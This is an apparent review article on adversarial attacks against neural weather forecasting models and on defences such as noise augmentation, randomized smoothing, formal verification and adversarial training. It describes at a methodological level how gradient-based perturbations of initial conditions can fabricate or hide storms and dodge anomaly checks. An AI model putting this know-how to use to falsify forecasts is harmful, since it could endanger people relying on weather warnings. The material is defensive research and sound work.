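# Defending learned weather models against manipulated initial conditions: adversarial training, noise augmentation and anomaly detection

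## What the attacks do and how a defence is judged

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. To forecast several days ahead, it runs repeatedly on its own output. Well-known examples are GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, FourCastNet, and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose global forecasts many national weather services use. On most measures these models now equal or beat older physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, and they produce a forecast in minutes on a single machine.

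Learned weather models share a weakness common among neural networks, which is that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can produce large changes in the output. An attacker could cause a false hurricane warning or a forecast of calm weather when a real storm is coming. Since 2025, several research groups have demonstrated such attacks on these models. Research on defences is less advanced. Most proposed defences come from image recognition or other kinds of forecasting, and few researchers have tried them on a weather model.

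### From observations to a forecast

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, based on observations from land stations, sea buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) report that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data, and count 49 contributing satellites from the United States, 14 from Europe and 3 from China. No single body controls all of these sources, which is one reason security researchers took an interest.

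The measurements rarely fall on the points of a regular grid, but a learned model needs a value for every variable at every grid point. Data assimilation produces these values. It starts with a short forecast from the previous estimate, which already covers the whole grid, and adjusts it to find the best compromise between that forecast and the new observations. The weight given to each depends on how much error forecasters expect in it. If a thermometer reads 20 °C where the short forecast has 0 °C, the estimate rises a lot if forecasters trust the thermometer and hardly changes if they doubt it. The result is called the analysis, and it is the best estimate of the current atmosphere on the grid. Meteorologists call the error of the short forecast the background error, and attack researchers use it as a yardstick for how large a manipulation may be.

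On a grid with points one degree apart, an analysis covers 65,160 locations and holds more than five million numbers. GenCast takes two consecutive analyses, twelve hours apart, and predicts the state twelve hours later. It then uses that prediction as the newest state and repeats the process, so a two-day forecast takes four steps. GenCast is a diffusion model, so each step starts from pure random noise and removes it in about 40 passes, guided by the two preceding states. Different starting noise gives a somewhat different forecast. A set of such forecasts for the same period is called an ensemble, and the differences between its members (the spread) indicate how uncertain the forecast is.

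The model receives no new observations once a run has begun. Any error in the analysis, accidental or deliberate, enters the first step, and the model carries it forward.

### What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to push the forecast towards an outcome the attacker wants. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, write the attacker's problem as a minimisation. With a limit on the size of the change added, it reads:

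$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \left\| F_T(x + \delta) - y^{*} \right\|^2$$

Here *x* is the analysis, *δ* the change to it, *F_T* the model's forecast *T* steps ahead, and *y\** the weather the attacker would like the forecast to show. The attacker looks for the *δ* that brings the forecast closest to this target, which can be a whole weather map or a single quantity in one place, such as the wind speed over London. The perturbation budget *ε* is the largest change the attacker is assumed able to make, and its value is meaningful only alongside the unit and the measure of size used.

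Solving this is practical because a neural network is differentiable. Training computes how each of the model's internal weights affects the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The same method can compute how each of the five million input values affects the forecast while the weights stay fixed. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, see this as the main difference from physics-based models, for which they judge that finding such a perturbation would take a prohibitive amount of computation. That may be slightly overstated, because forecasting centres have for decades run adjoint versions of their physics-based models, which compute similar gradients. But adjoint models are specialist tools, whereas standard software computes a learned model's gradients automatically.

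Random errors of the same size do far less harm. Arif and colleagues note that when FourCastNet's developers added random noise to its initial conditions, the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed one, although averaging hides some of the harm because the errors of individual forecasts partly cancel. In a deliberately chosen perturbation, millions of tiny changes all push the forecast the same way, whereas random changes would mostly offset one another. In their experiment on FourCastNet, Arif and colleagues put no limit on the perturbation's size and tried to make the one-day forecast look like the weather of day five. The manipulated temperature forecast was closer to that false target than to the true weather of day one. They acknowledge that a meteorologist could readily spot such a crude attack, and they then confined the perturbation to one variable or one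 region and smoothed it.

### The GenCast study

Imgrund and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment so far, presented at the 2025 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). They attacked GenCast on a one-degree grid, using 2022 data from ERA5, a public archive of past analyses. They drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date. For each place, they altered the analyses from two days before the chosen date to try to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there. They judged the result by the median of a five-member ensemble.

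The threshold for an "extreme" was calculated by finding the largest departure from normal for the time of year, for each location and year in the archive, then taking the 99th percentile of those yearly maxima and averaging it over the globe. The same number of degrees above normal therefore counts as extreme in both Leipzig and Ho Chi Minh City.

Imgrund and colleagues base the attack's noise budget on an attacker who controls one polar-orbiting satellite out of roughly a hundred satellites that feed ECMWF's data assimilation. They reason that one satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error on average. Observation error is usually larger than background error, so background error gives a cautious lower bound. They cap the added noise for each variable at 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation and require the changes to average to zero.

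| Forecast variable | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (12-hour average) | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | below 0.05% | +221 mm |

All three thresholds are well below the cap. The wind threshold is equivalent to about 111 km/h, roughly hurricane strength. Attacks on places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise than attacks on places near it, but still less than the cap. Two attacks other researchers designed for image generators and robot controllers did much worse under the same conditions, and neither reached the threshold for wind or rain.

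The perturbation spreads over the whole globe, and the percentages describe its strength. The abstract says the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, which could be misread as meaning that only a few measurements are falsified. The unit is also slightly ambiguous. Taken literally, the perturbation's standard deviation is at most 0.25% of the background error's. If "increase in noise" instead means that the total may grow by 0.25%, the perturbation can reach about 7% of the background error, because independent errors add in squares (√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07). For a variable with a background error of 1 °C, the limit is 0.0025 °C under the first interpretation and 0.07 °C under the second. Both are far smaller than the error the analysis already contains, but finding or absorbing the perturbation is a rather different task in each case.

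Hiding a real event is the more dangerous use of these attacks, and the evidence on it consists of three case studies. In each, Imgrund and colleagues used the full 0.25% budget two and a half days before the event's peak.

- Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020, and GenCast forecast it correctly. With the perturbation, the rain vanished from the target region. The steps in between looked plausible too: the storm rained itself out over the ocean and weakened before it reached land.
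- For the European heat wave of 2006 they targeted only the eastern part, and the extreme heat disappeared from neighbouring areas as well. The attack overshot. The forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in midsummer, which a forecaster on duty would surely question.
- For Hurricane Katrina in 2005 they lowered the forecast wind at the true landfall site and raised it at another. The predicted track moved away from New Orleans.

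Three famous events are not enough to establish a success rate, and the Amphan result does not show that every storm can be hidden. The three cases do show that the same perturbation budget can push a forecast in either direction.

### What the attacker is assumed to have

These results depend on two large assumptions, and any claim about a defence inherits them.

The attacker in the GenCast study is white-box, meaning they have the model's weights and can compute its gradients. This is more realistic for weather than for most commercial AI because the leading weather models are public. Without the weights, an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the forecasts typically needs thousands of attempts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that even 1,000 attempts would take 500 days against a system that runs every twelve hours. An attacker could also train an imitation of a secret model on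 its published forecasts and attack that instead, but Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow too.

The other assumption, that an attacker can change the analysis itself, is weaker, because a real attacker could only change observations before data assimilation. Assimilation weighs each reading against its neighbours and a short forecast, and quality control throws out readings that look wrong. Assimilation also tends to spread an observation's influence smoothly over the surrounding area, so a finely tuned pattern might not survive. Imgrund and colleagues answer that their budget is conservative and their perturbations are unbiased, so a single compromised satellite could plausibly have the same effect on the analysis. They did not test this by running a data assimilation system with falsified satellite data. The published algorithm also takes the two analyses as given, although a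 real attacker would have to act before they existed and work from a forecast of them. And since weather services issue new forecasts continually, the attacker would have to keep up the manipulation until people had acted on the false forecast.

Some newer models skip data assimilation and forecast directly from observations. Mahendran and colleagues describe work of this kind at ECMWF. An attacker with the weights of such a model could compute gradients with respect to individual readings.

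Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) use a different set-up in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*. Their attacker wants to redirect the predicted track of a tropical cyclone, and has full access to GraphCast but not to the separate program that finds cyclones in its forecasts. In one example, they shift the forecast track of Hurricane Maria towards a region full of oil refineries, as someone might do to profit from a jump in energy prices. Their main method first alters GraphCast's forecast, then uses the altered forecast as a guide for constructing a false input. Their set-up is useful here because it includes a defender, who trains a detector on clean historical weather and uses it to estimate how likely each new input is.

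### Whether anyone has done it

Nobody is known to have attacked a working forecast system in this way. In a white paper dated 2 February 2026, Mahendran and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case outside theoretical settings. They wrote the paper at the technology company Eviden for ECMWF's part of Destination Earth, a European Union initiative. Two of its three reviewers work at ECMWF, but it has a disclaimer saying the views are the authors' own, so it is not ECMWF policy.

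A motive for tampering with weather data is easier to establish. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature at Météo-France's station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes on the evening of 15 April 2026. A similar spike occurred on 6 April. The prediction market Polymarket used that station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and one trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, who were still investigating when the story appeared.

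If it was tampering, it was crude and did not involve learned models. The suspected aim was to falsify a reading, and people online speculated about a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The spike quickly drew suspicion because no other station in the area recorded it, and a meteorologist who monitors the site for insurance contracts noticed that humidity had plunged at the same moment. The perturbations in the GenCast study would leave no such trace at any single station. But the case shows that people may be willing to tamper with weather instruments for a fairly modest sum.

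### Where a defence can sit, and what to ask of it

A defence can act during training, before the forecast or beside it.

Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training inputs but keeps the original targets, which is meant to teach the model to ignore small errors. Adversarial training instead uses perturbations computed at each training step to make the model's error as large as possible within a set size limit.

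Other defences leave the model unchanged and act on the analysis before the forecast begins. Projection replaces the analysis with the nearest or most likely state under a learned description of past atmospheric states, which should remove anything unnatural. An anomaly detector only scores how unusual the analysis is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Anomaly detection is the only defence that Imgrund and colleagues assessed quantitatively, and the result was unfavourable.

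A weather service can check a forecast by comparing members of an ensemble, a learned model with a physics-based one, or forecasts made from different sets of observations. Disagreement is a warning sign. The GenCast attack succeeded against the median of a small ensemble, so averaging a few runs of the same model is not a sufficient defence by itself.

A defence has to be judged first by its effect on clean skill, meaning forecast accuracy on untampered inputs with the defence switched on. As long as attacks are rare or non-existent, almost all inputs are untampered, so even a small loss of accuracy affects forecasts every day. Preserving clean skill is harder in weather forecasting than in image recognition. A sticker on a stop sign should never change what the sign means, but a small difference in today's atmosphere sometimes decides whether a storm forms. Mahendran and colleagues raise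 this objection to adversarial training in particular, because a model that has learned to disregard every small change will also disregard some real weather. For an anomaly detector, the corresponding measure is the false-alarm rate, which is the share of untampered inputs that it flags. Imgrund and colleagues point out that extreme weather is anomalous by definition, so false alarms may well come on the days when the forecast matters most.

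The other test is whether the defence survives an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and designs the perturbation to defeat both it and the model. The attack studies already contain small examples of this. When Arif and colleagues confined their perturbation to one region, it left a clearly visible patch in the data, so they added a penalty for roughness to the optimisation, which made the perturbation much harder to see. Deng and colleagues likewise constrained their attack so that the false cyclone tracks would not zigzag. In both cases, the attacker added a term to the minimisation to get past a check the defender would be likely to use. Results against attacks designed without knowledge of a defence are therefore an upper bound on its performance, and may greatly overstate how well it would work in practice. Researchers have developed rules for testing defences fairly against adaptive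 attackers, mainly through work on image classifiers.

Relying on the attacker's ignorance of the model would be risky. ECMWF regularly publishes its models as a matter of principle, and a defence that consists of better-trained weights is published with them.

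## Training with random noise and averaging forecasts over it

Noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training inputs, is the simplest defence to build. A related defence, smoothing, adds the noise at forecast time. Forecasters run the model on many noisy copies of the analysis and take the mean or median of the results. Both defences reduce the harm from random errors but help much less against perturbations chosen by an attacker. For a simple model, one can calculate how much less.

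### What noise does during training

Suppose a model forecasts a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature in London, as a weighted sum *w·x* of its input values *x*. If the true temperature is *y*, the model's error, or residual, is *r = w·x − y*. Now add independent noise *n* with standard deviation *s* to every input. The error becomes *r + w·n*, and its square, averaged over the noise, is

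$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r + w\cdot n)^2\right] = r^2 + s^2\|w\|^2$$

The cross term 2*r*(*w·n*) disappears because the noise averages to zero. Training with noise therefore minimises the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on ‖*w*‖², the sum of the squared weights, which measures how strongly the forecast reacts to changes in the input.

A linear model that reads 100 neighbouring thermometers, all showing about the same temperature, could put a weight of 1 on one of them, which gives ‖*w*‖² = 1, or a weight of 0.01 on each, which gives ‖*w*‖² = 0.01. Both versions fit clean data equally well, but the penalty on ‖*w*‖² favours the second, in which random errors largely cancel. Roughly the same result holds for a neural network when the noise is small, with the network's gradient in place of *w* and an extra term for the curvature of its response.

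In practice the noise is often tiny. In a typical example, *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026), a study of simplified physical simulations rather than weather, uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 on inputs rescaled to a common range. It adds no noise during the first 10% of training steps, so that the model can first fit the data, or during the last 20%, which serve as a final refinement.

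### Why a chosen perturbation does more harm

In the earlier example of 100 thermometers with equal weights, random errors of size *s* typically move the forecast by *s*/10. An attacker who raises every thermometer reading by *s* makes a change of the same total size but moves the forecast by *s*, ten times as far.

The factor of ten is the square root of the number of inputs, 100, and the same square-root relation holds for any linear forecast. With *d* inputs, noise of strength *s* has a total length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about *s*√*d* and typically moves the forecast by *s*‖*w*‖. A perturbation of the same length that points along *w* moves it by *s*√*d*‖*w*‖, which is √*d* times as far. For an analysis with five million values, √*d* is about 2,200.

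Noise training still helps a little, because both effects shrink as ‖*w*‖ shrinks. But in the linear model, noise of strength *s* on every input gives the same penalty as a chosen perturbation whose total length over all inputs is only *s*. GenCast's input is two analyses, about ten million values, and the attack on it capped the perturbation at 0.25% of the background error. The total length of such a perturbation is 0.0025 × √10,000,000, or about 8 times the background error of a single value. To match it, a developer would have to train on noise about 8 times as strong as the errors an analysis normally contains. Under the looser reading of the budget, in which the perturbation may reach 7% of the background error, the noise would have to be over 200 times as strong as those errors.

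Real models depart from these calculations in both directions. Background errors are correlated between nearby grid points, so a short forecast that is too warm over Berlin is probably too warm over Potsdam as well. Correlated errors cancel less, so the gap between natural and chosen errors is smaller than √*d* suggests. A developer could also train on noise with realistic patterns, which would concentrate the penalty on directions that matter more. On the other hand, a neural network can be flat in most directions around a training example and steep in a few, and random noise will rarely point in the steep ones.

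### The FourCastNet comparison

Arif and colleagues made the best-known comparison of random and deliberately chosen changes in a weather model. FourCastNet's developers had added random noise with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of each variable, and the average forecast stayed close to the undisturbed one. Two chosen perturbations shifted the forecast substantially, although they were smaller than the noise in total length. One altered only the temperature two metres above the ground and had 0.565 times the length of the noise, and the other altered only a patch over South America and had 0.105 times the length.

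The regional attack changed the forecast over South America, but the resulting temperatures did not resemble the attacker's target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model dilutes a local perturbation by mixing information between regions.

The two ratios also make the perturbations look weaker than they were. The noise covered 20 variables at all 721 × 1,440 grid points, almost 21 million values, whereas the temperature perturbation changed only one variable. Per altered value, the temperature perturbation was 0.565 × √20, or about 2.5 times as strong as the noise. The regional patch covered 200 × 300 points and was about twice as strong as the noise where it applied. If the global standard deviation of surface temperature is roughly 20 °C, both perturbations typically changed the temperature by more than 10 °C, which a forecaster would notice even with smooth edges.

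A fairer control would have added random noise of the same strength to the same variable and region, and compared single forecasts with single forecasts instead of with an average. Without that control, the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing the perturbation's direction from the effect of concentrating it in one variable and region. The GenCast study is better evidence on this point, since its perturbations were a small fraction of the background error and Imgrund and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable from natural noise. Testing noise augmentation as a defence would require retraining a model on noise and attacking it again, which the researchers did not do in either study. Nobody seems to have run this test on a weather model.

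### Weather models started from noisy analyses

Several groups have tested existing weather models by adding random noise to the analysis. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added noise to the analysis of 13 September 2018 and forecast Florence's track for the next three and a half days, with 30 runs at each noise level. Noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation hardly affected the track. Errors grew at noise levels of 20% and above, though even at 50% the storm moved in broadly the right direction. The forecast storm was too weak at every noise level, including zero.

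Noise that did not average to zero was far more damaging, and the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. But even the smallest offset tested was large, at 2% of a variable's mean. For air pressure at sea level, that is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth, the difference between a fine day and a deep storm. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a small bias in one satellite instrument would affect forecasts.

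Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, used much stronger noise, a full standard deviation of each variable, and followed the forecasts for far longer. The models behaved very differently:

- Aurora, a large model developed at Microsoft, and SFNO, the design behind FourCastNetv2, removed the noise over successive steps and returned to realistic weather.
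- Pangu-Weather also reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields.
- GraphCast's error grew exponentially from early on.
- AIFS gave mixed results, with forecasts that the noise severely disturbed.

SFNO also failed at ten standard deviations, but Aurora still recovered. Aurora produced realistic weather even when started from a picture of a cat.

A model's return to realistic fields does not protect it against attack, because a successful attack also produces plausible but wrong weather. Aurora's forecast from the cat picture was plausible for the season, but it could not be correct because there was no real atmosphere behind the picture to recover. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar effect with noisy analyses. Over the first ten days, the difference from the clean forecast first fell, as the model removed noise, and then rose as the two forecasts diverged.

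The cause of this denoising ability is unclear. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora with different attention windows, normalisation and resolutions, and almost all of them stayed stable, so they suspect the ability comes from the core architecture. These tests all used random noise, so the √*d* argument applies to them.

### Noise for stability and noise for spread

Weather modellers already use noise in training for two reasons unrelated to attacks, but this mostly does not protect current models against them.

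One reason is to keep long forecasts stable. A model trained only on clean analyses meets its own imperfect output from the second step onwards. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, write the growth of the error *e* from one step to the next as

$$e_t \approx (J_g + J_\epsilon)\, e_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here *J_g* is the sensitivity of the real atmosphere to small changes, *J_ε* is the model's error in that sensitivity, and *ε_t* is the new error made in this step. Training with noise reduces the model's tendency to amplify earlier errors, but random noise does not closely resemble the errors a model makes. Cai and Lin trained a simple classifier to tell real analyses from one-step forecasts by a regional model for Taiwan. The classifier was almost always right, although the maps looked the same to the eye. They propose fine-tuning the forecast model on its own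 one-step forecasts.

The equation also shows why noise augmentation shares the weakness that Mahendran and colleagues see in adversarial training. A perfect weather model would keep the real sensitivity, *J_g*, and have no false sensitivity, so *J_ε* = 0. Noise training penalizes the sum of the two, so with enough noise the model loses real sensitivity as well as false.

The other reason for using noise is to give an ensemble a realistic spread. AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's model, gives each member its own random numbers, which a small network converts into adjustments inside the main model's layers (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, *AIFS-CRPS*, 2024). FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, uses a single list of 32 random numbers per member and step, which affects the whole globe at once. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price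 and colleagues, 2025) reports that FGN forecasts better than GenCast and runs eight times as fast.

Both models train on variants of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of forecasts with what happened. For two members *x₁* and *x₂* and the true value *y*, the version used for FGN is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

If the true temperature is 20 °C and both members forecast 18 °C, the score is 2. If one forecasts 18 °C and the other 22 °C, the score is 0, the best possible for a single case. So training teaches the model to turn noise into different forecasts, whereas noise augmentation teaches it to ignore noise. AIFS-CRPS also doesn't add the noise to the analysis. All members start from the same analysis in training, so the model is not trained on wrong ones. Lang and colleagues mention that members could start from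 different analyses, which would come closer to noise augmentation with realistic errors, but they did not train the model that way.

Noise of this kind does not even guarantee stability. In the year-long runs by Lehmann and colleagues, AIFS-CRPS broke down earlier than the ordinary AIFS. GenCast is also trained with noise, but the attack by Imgrund and colleagues still succeeded against it, and it produced runaway values in several variables after 71 to 91 days.

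### The cost in clean skill

There is no good measurement of how much accuracy a weather model loses on untampered analyses when it is trained with noise augmentation. The nearest evidence is for L2 regularisation, a direct penalty on squared weights that has a similar effect and is equivalent to noise augmentation in the linear model above. *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) reports that an earlier group used L2 regularisation to stabilise long forecasts, and that accuracy one step ahead became worse.

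In other applications, training with noise can raise or lower accuracy. It can help when a model has too little data and has started to memorise it. Weather models train on about forty years of global analyses, so they may benefit less, though those years contain few extreme storms. The effect also depends on the amount of noise. Noise of 0.0005 standard deviations is probably too small to reduce accuracy noticeably or to give meaningful protection against manipulated initial conditions.

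### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing needs no retraining and can come with a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, the forecaster adds fresh noise of strength *σ* to the analysis many times, runs the model on each copy and averages the forecasts. FourCastNet's mean forecast under noise of 0.3 was in effect a smoothed forecast, and it stayed close to the undisturbed forecast, which suggests that smoothing need not badly degrade forecasts from clean data. Nobody attacked that average, so it doesn't show whether smoothing protects against manipulation. The five-member median in the GenCast study doesn't test this either, because its members shared the same manipulated analyses and differed in the model's internal noise.

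Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, showed why the median is a better choice than the mean. They wanted to protect systems that draw boxes around objects in images, where the output is a set of coordinates. A few wild outputs can drag a mean a long way, so any guarantee for the mean depends on the most extreme value the model could ever produce. The median barely reacts to a few outliers. For a perturbation *δ* of total length at most *ε*, their result gives

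$$h_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{1/2}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

Here *h_p(x)* is the value below which a share *p* of the noisy forecasts falls, so *h_½(x)* is the median. The function *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations above the mean, so *Φ*(0) is 0.5 and *Φ*(1) is about 0.84.

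The noisy copies of the true analysis form a cloud of width *σ*, and those of the manipulated analysis form an identical cloud whose centre is at most *ε* away. If *ε* is small compared with *σ*, the clouds overlap so much that the model receives nearly the same mixture of inputs in both cases. When *ε* is half of *σ*, the median forecast from the manipulated copies must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the forecasts from the true ones. A forecaster who has only the manipulated analysis can likewise bound the median that the true one would have given. These bounds hold for any model and any attack that stays within *ε*, even if the attacker has the model's weights and adapts to the defence.

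The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but it comes back through *ε*, which is the length over all inputs together. For the regional attack on FourCastNet, with noise of 0.3, the ratio is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} \approx 0.105 \times \sqrt{721 \times 1440 \times 20} \approx 478$$

*Φ*(−478) has almost 50,000 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. The bound therefore gives no information, because it only places the attacked median between the lowest and highest forecasts the model could give. For the attack on temperature alone, the ratio is over 2,500.

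The defence comes closer to working against an attacker with the GenCast budget. If the noise is as strong as the background error, the literal reading of that budget gives a ratio of about 8. The bound then depends on forecasts rarer than one in a hundred trillion, and no weather service can run enough copies to find them. With 1,000 copies, the largest usable ratio is between 2 and 3. Noise 8 times as strong as the background error would lower the ratio to 1 and give a meaningful guarantee, with a bound running from the 16th to the 84th percentile. But for a variable with a background error of 1 °C and a standard deviation of 20 °C, that noise would be 40% of the standard deviation, and FourCastNetv2 began to lose Florence's track at 20%. Under the looser reading of the budget, the same guarantee would require noise over 200 times as strong as the background error.

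When the bound is empty, there is no guarantee against an attack, but smoothing might still help in practice. However, if the noise moves a hurricane's predicted position by 100 km from copy to copy, most places have strong winds in only a minority of copies, and taking the median at each point can erase the hurricane. Taking the median of a single quantity, such as the highest wind anywhere along a coast, avoids some of this problem. Putting a denoiser in front of the model, as Chiang and colleagues did, can also narrow the spread of forecasts without losing the guarantee.

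### Smoothing in other forecasting fields

Researchers have tested smoothed models against attacks in other kinds of forecasting, where inputs are far smaller. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) combined smoothing with noise augmentation for single time series, such as demand for one product, and reported better forecasts under attack.

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, moved on to forecasting ten related series at a time. This is somewhat closer to weather, because the attacker falsifies some series to spoil the forecast of another. The table gives their forecast losses for electricity use under one of two attack methods, where lower is better. The smoothed model had also trained on noise.

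| Series altered | No defence | Noise augmentation | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.366 | 0.376 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.708 | 0.707 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Both defences improved the forecasts on clean data, presumably by preventing overfitting, and this improvement accounts for most of their advantage under mild attack. The advantage shrank as the attacker altered more series and was gone at seven. Results under the other attack method were more erratic. Both defences did worse than no defence when one series was altered, but better when all nine were. Training on worst-case perturbations generally held up better against attacks on many series. A GenCast-style perturbation resembles these attacks more than attacks on a few series, because it changes every value on the globe.

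A newer test had more favourable results. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) predicted vehicles' paths by averaging forecasts over 20 noisy copies of each vehicle's past movement. For one model at German roundabouts, an attack that could displace the vehicle by up to 25 cm raised the average error from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. When noise was added to the steering and acceleration in both training and forecasting, the error under attack was 0.49 m.

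The same defence tripled that model's error on clean data, to 0.38 m. Another model at the same roundabouts became slightly more accurate on clean data when smoothing was added only at forecast time. The abstract's claim that smoothing does not compromise normal accuracy is therefore too general, and Schumann and colleagues note the exception. When the first model was trained without noise, adding strong noise to the controls roughly doubled its error under attack, to 10.6 m. A vehicle's recent path consists of relatively few numbers, so √*d* is small and random noise has a reasonable chance of covering the directions an attacker would use, but this advantage disappears with millions of inputs.

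### Formal verification

Smoothing gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, while formal verification aims for certainty. Verification software follows the full range of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, and tries to prove that none of them leads to a forbidden output. If the resulting range is too wide to settle the question, the software splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Arif and colleagues call verification vital future work for weather models.

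Formal verification does not seem to have reached learned weather models yet. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the test problems used in the field's annual competition, which include power grids, aircraft taxiing and image recognition, but apparently no weather model. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. GraphCast has only about 37 million weights, so the number of weights alone is not the obstacle. But FourCastNet's input is about 138 times as large as VGG-16's, and a forecast passes through the network again at every step, so if the calculated range of outputs is wider than necessary, the excess carries over and grows.

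Another difficulty is that many weather models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition are very small. They have two or three layers and classify small images with only about 60% accuracy, even without an attack.

Even with much faster software, someone would have to decide what to prove. One candidate is "No perturbation within the budget can create a hurricane-force wind forecast", but an accurate model should fail that test on days when the atmosphere is close to producing such a wind.

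## Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training works like noise augmentation, but it uses perturbations found by searching for the most damaging ones instead of drawing them at random. It is among the best-tested defences for image classifiers, where the usual version comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018). Nobody appears to have published a test of it on a global or regional weather model, so the arguments for and against using it there are based on calculation, experiments on how learned weather models respond to small changes, and a few tests in other kinds of forecasting.

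### One training step

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, *θ*, to make the average error of its forecasts small. Adversarial training adjusts them to make the average worst-case error small:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| F_\theta(x+\delta) - y \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here *x* is an analysis from the archive, *y* is the analysis some hours later, and *F_θ* is the model. For each training example, the inner maximization finds the perturbation *δ* within the budget *ε* that makes the forecast as bad as possible. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast error under that perturbation.

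No method finds the exact maximum for a network with millions of inputs, so developers settle for a short search. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take an analysis and its target, and set *δ* to zero or to small random values.
2. Run the model on *x* + *δ*, measure the error, and compute how the error depends on each input value.
3. Move *δ* a small distance in the direction that raises the error, and scale it back if it now exceeds the budget.
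4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken *K* steps.
5. Run the model on the final *x* + *δ* and update the weights to reduce the error there.

In symbols, with step size *η* and with Π_ε for the scaling back, each search step is

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[\delta_i + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\left\|F_\theta(x+\delta_i)-y\right\|^2\right]$$

An attacker runs nearly the same search as adversarial training, but with a different goal. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) subtracts the gradient of the predicted rainfall over a region to lower that rainfall. This similarity is the main attraction of adversarial training, because it trains the model against the white-box attacks that a weather service with public models has to expect.

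Adversarial training only protects against the kinds of perturbation that the training search covers. A model trained against perturbations that degrade the six-hour forecast may still be vulnerable to one that degrades the forecast for day three, and perturbations larger than those allowed in training may defeat the defense entirely.

### What the search costs

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the forecast and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each step of the search for a worst-case perturbation adds another forward and backward pass, so a search with *K* steps multiplies the computation by about *K* + 1. With ten search steps, a model that normally trains for four weeks would need about ten months on the same hardware.

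Adversarial training takes more computation for longer forecasts. To find the perturbation that does the most harm after two or three days, the search has to run the model forward through every step in between and then backpropagate through all of them. GraphCast's training already includes forecasts of up to three days, or twelve six-hour steps. Ten search steps would increase the work per training example from 12 forward and 12 backward passes to 132 of each. The hardware would also have to hold the intermediate results of all twelve six-hour steps in memory, or compute them twice.

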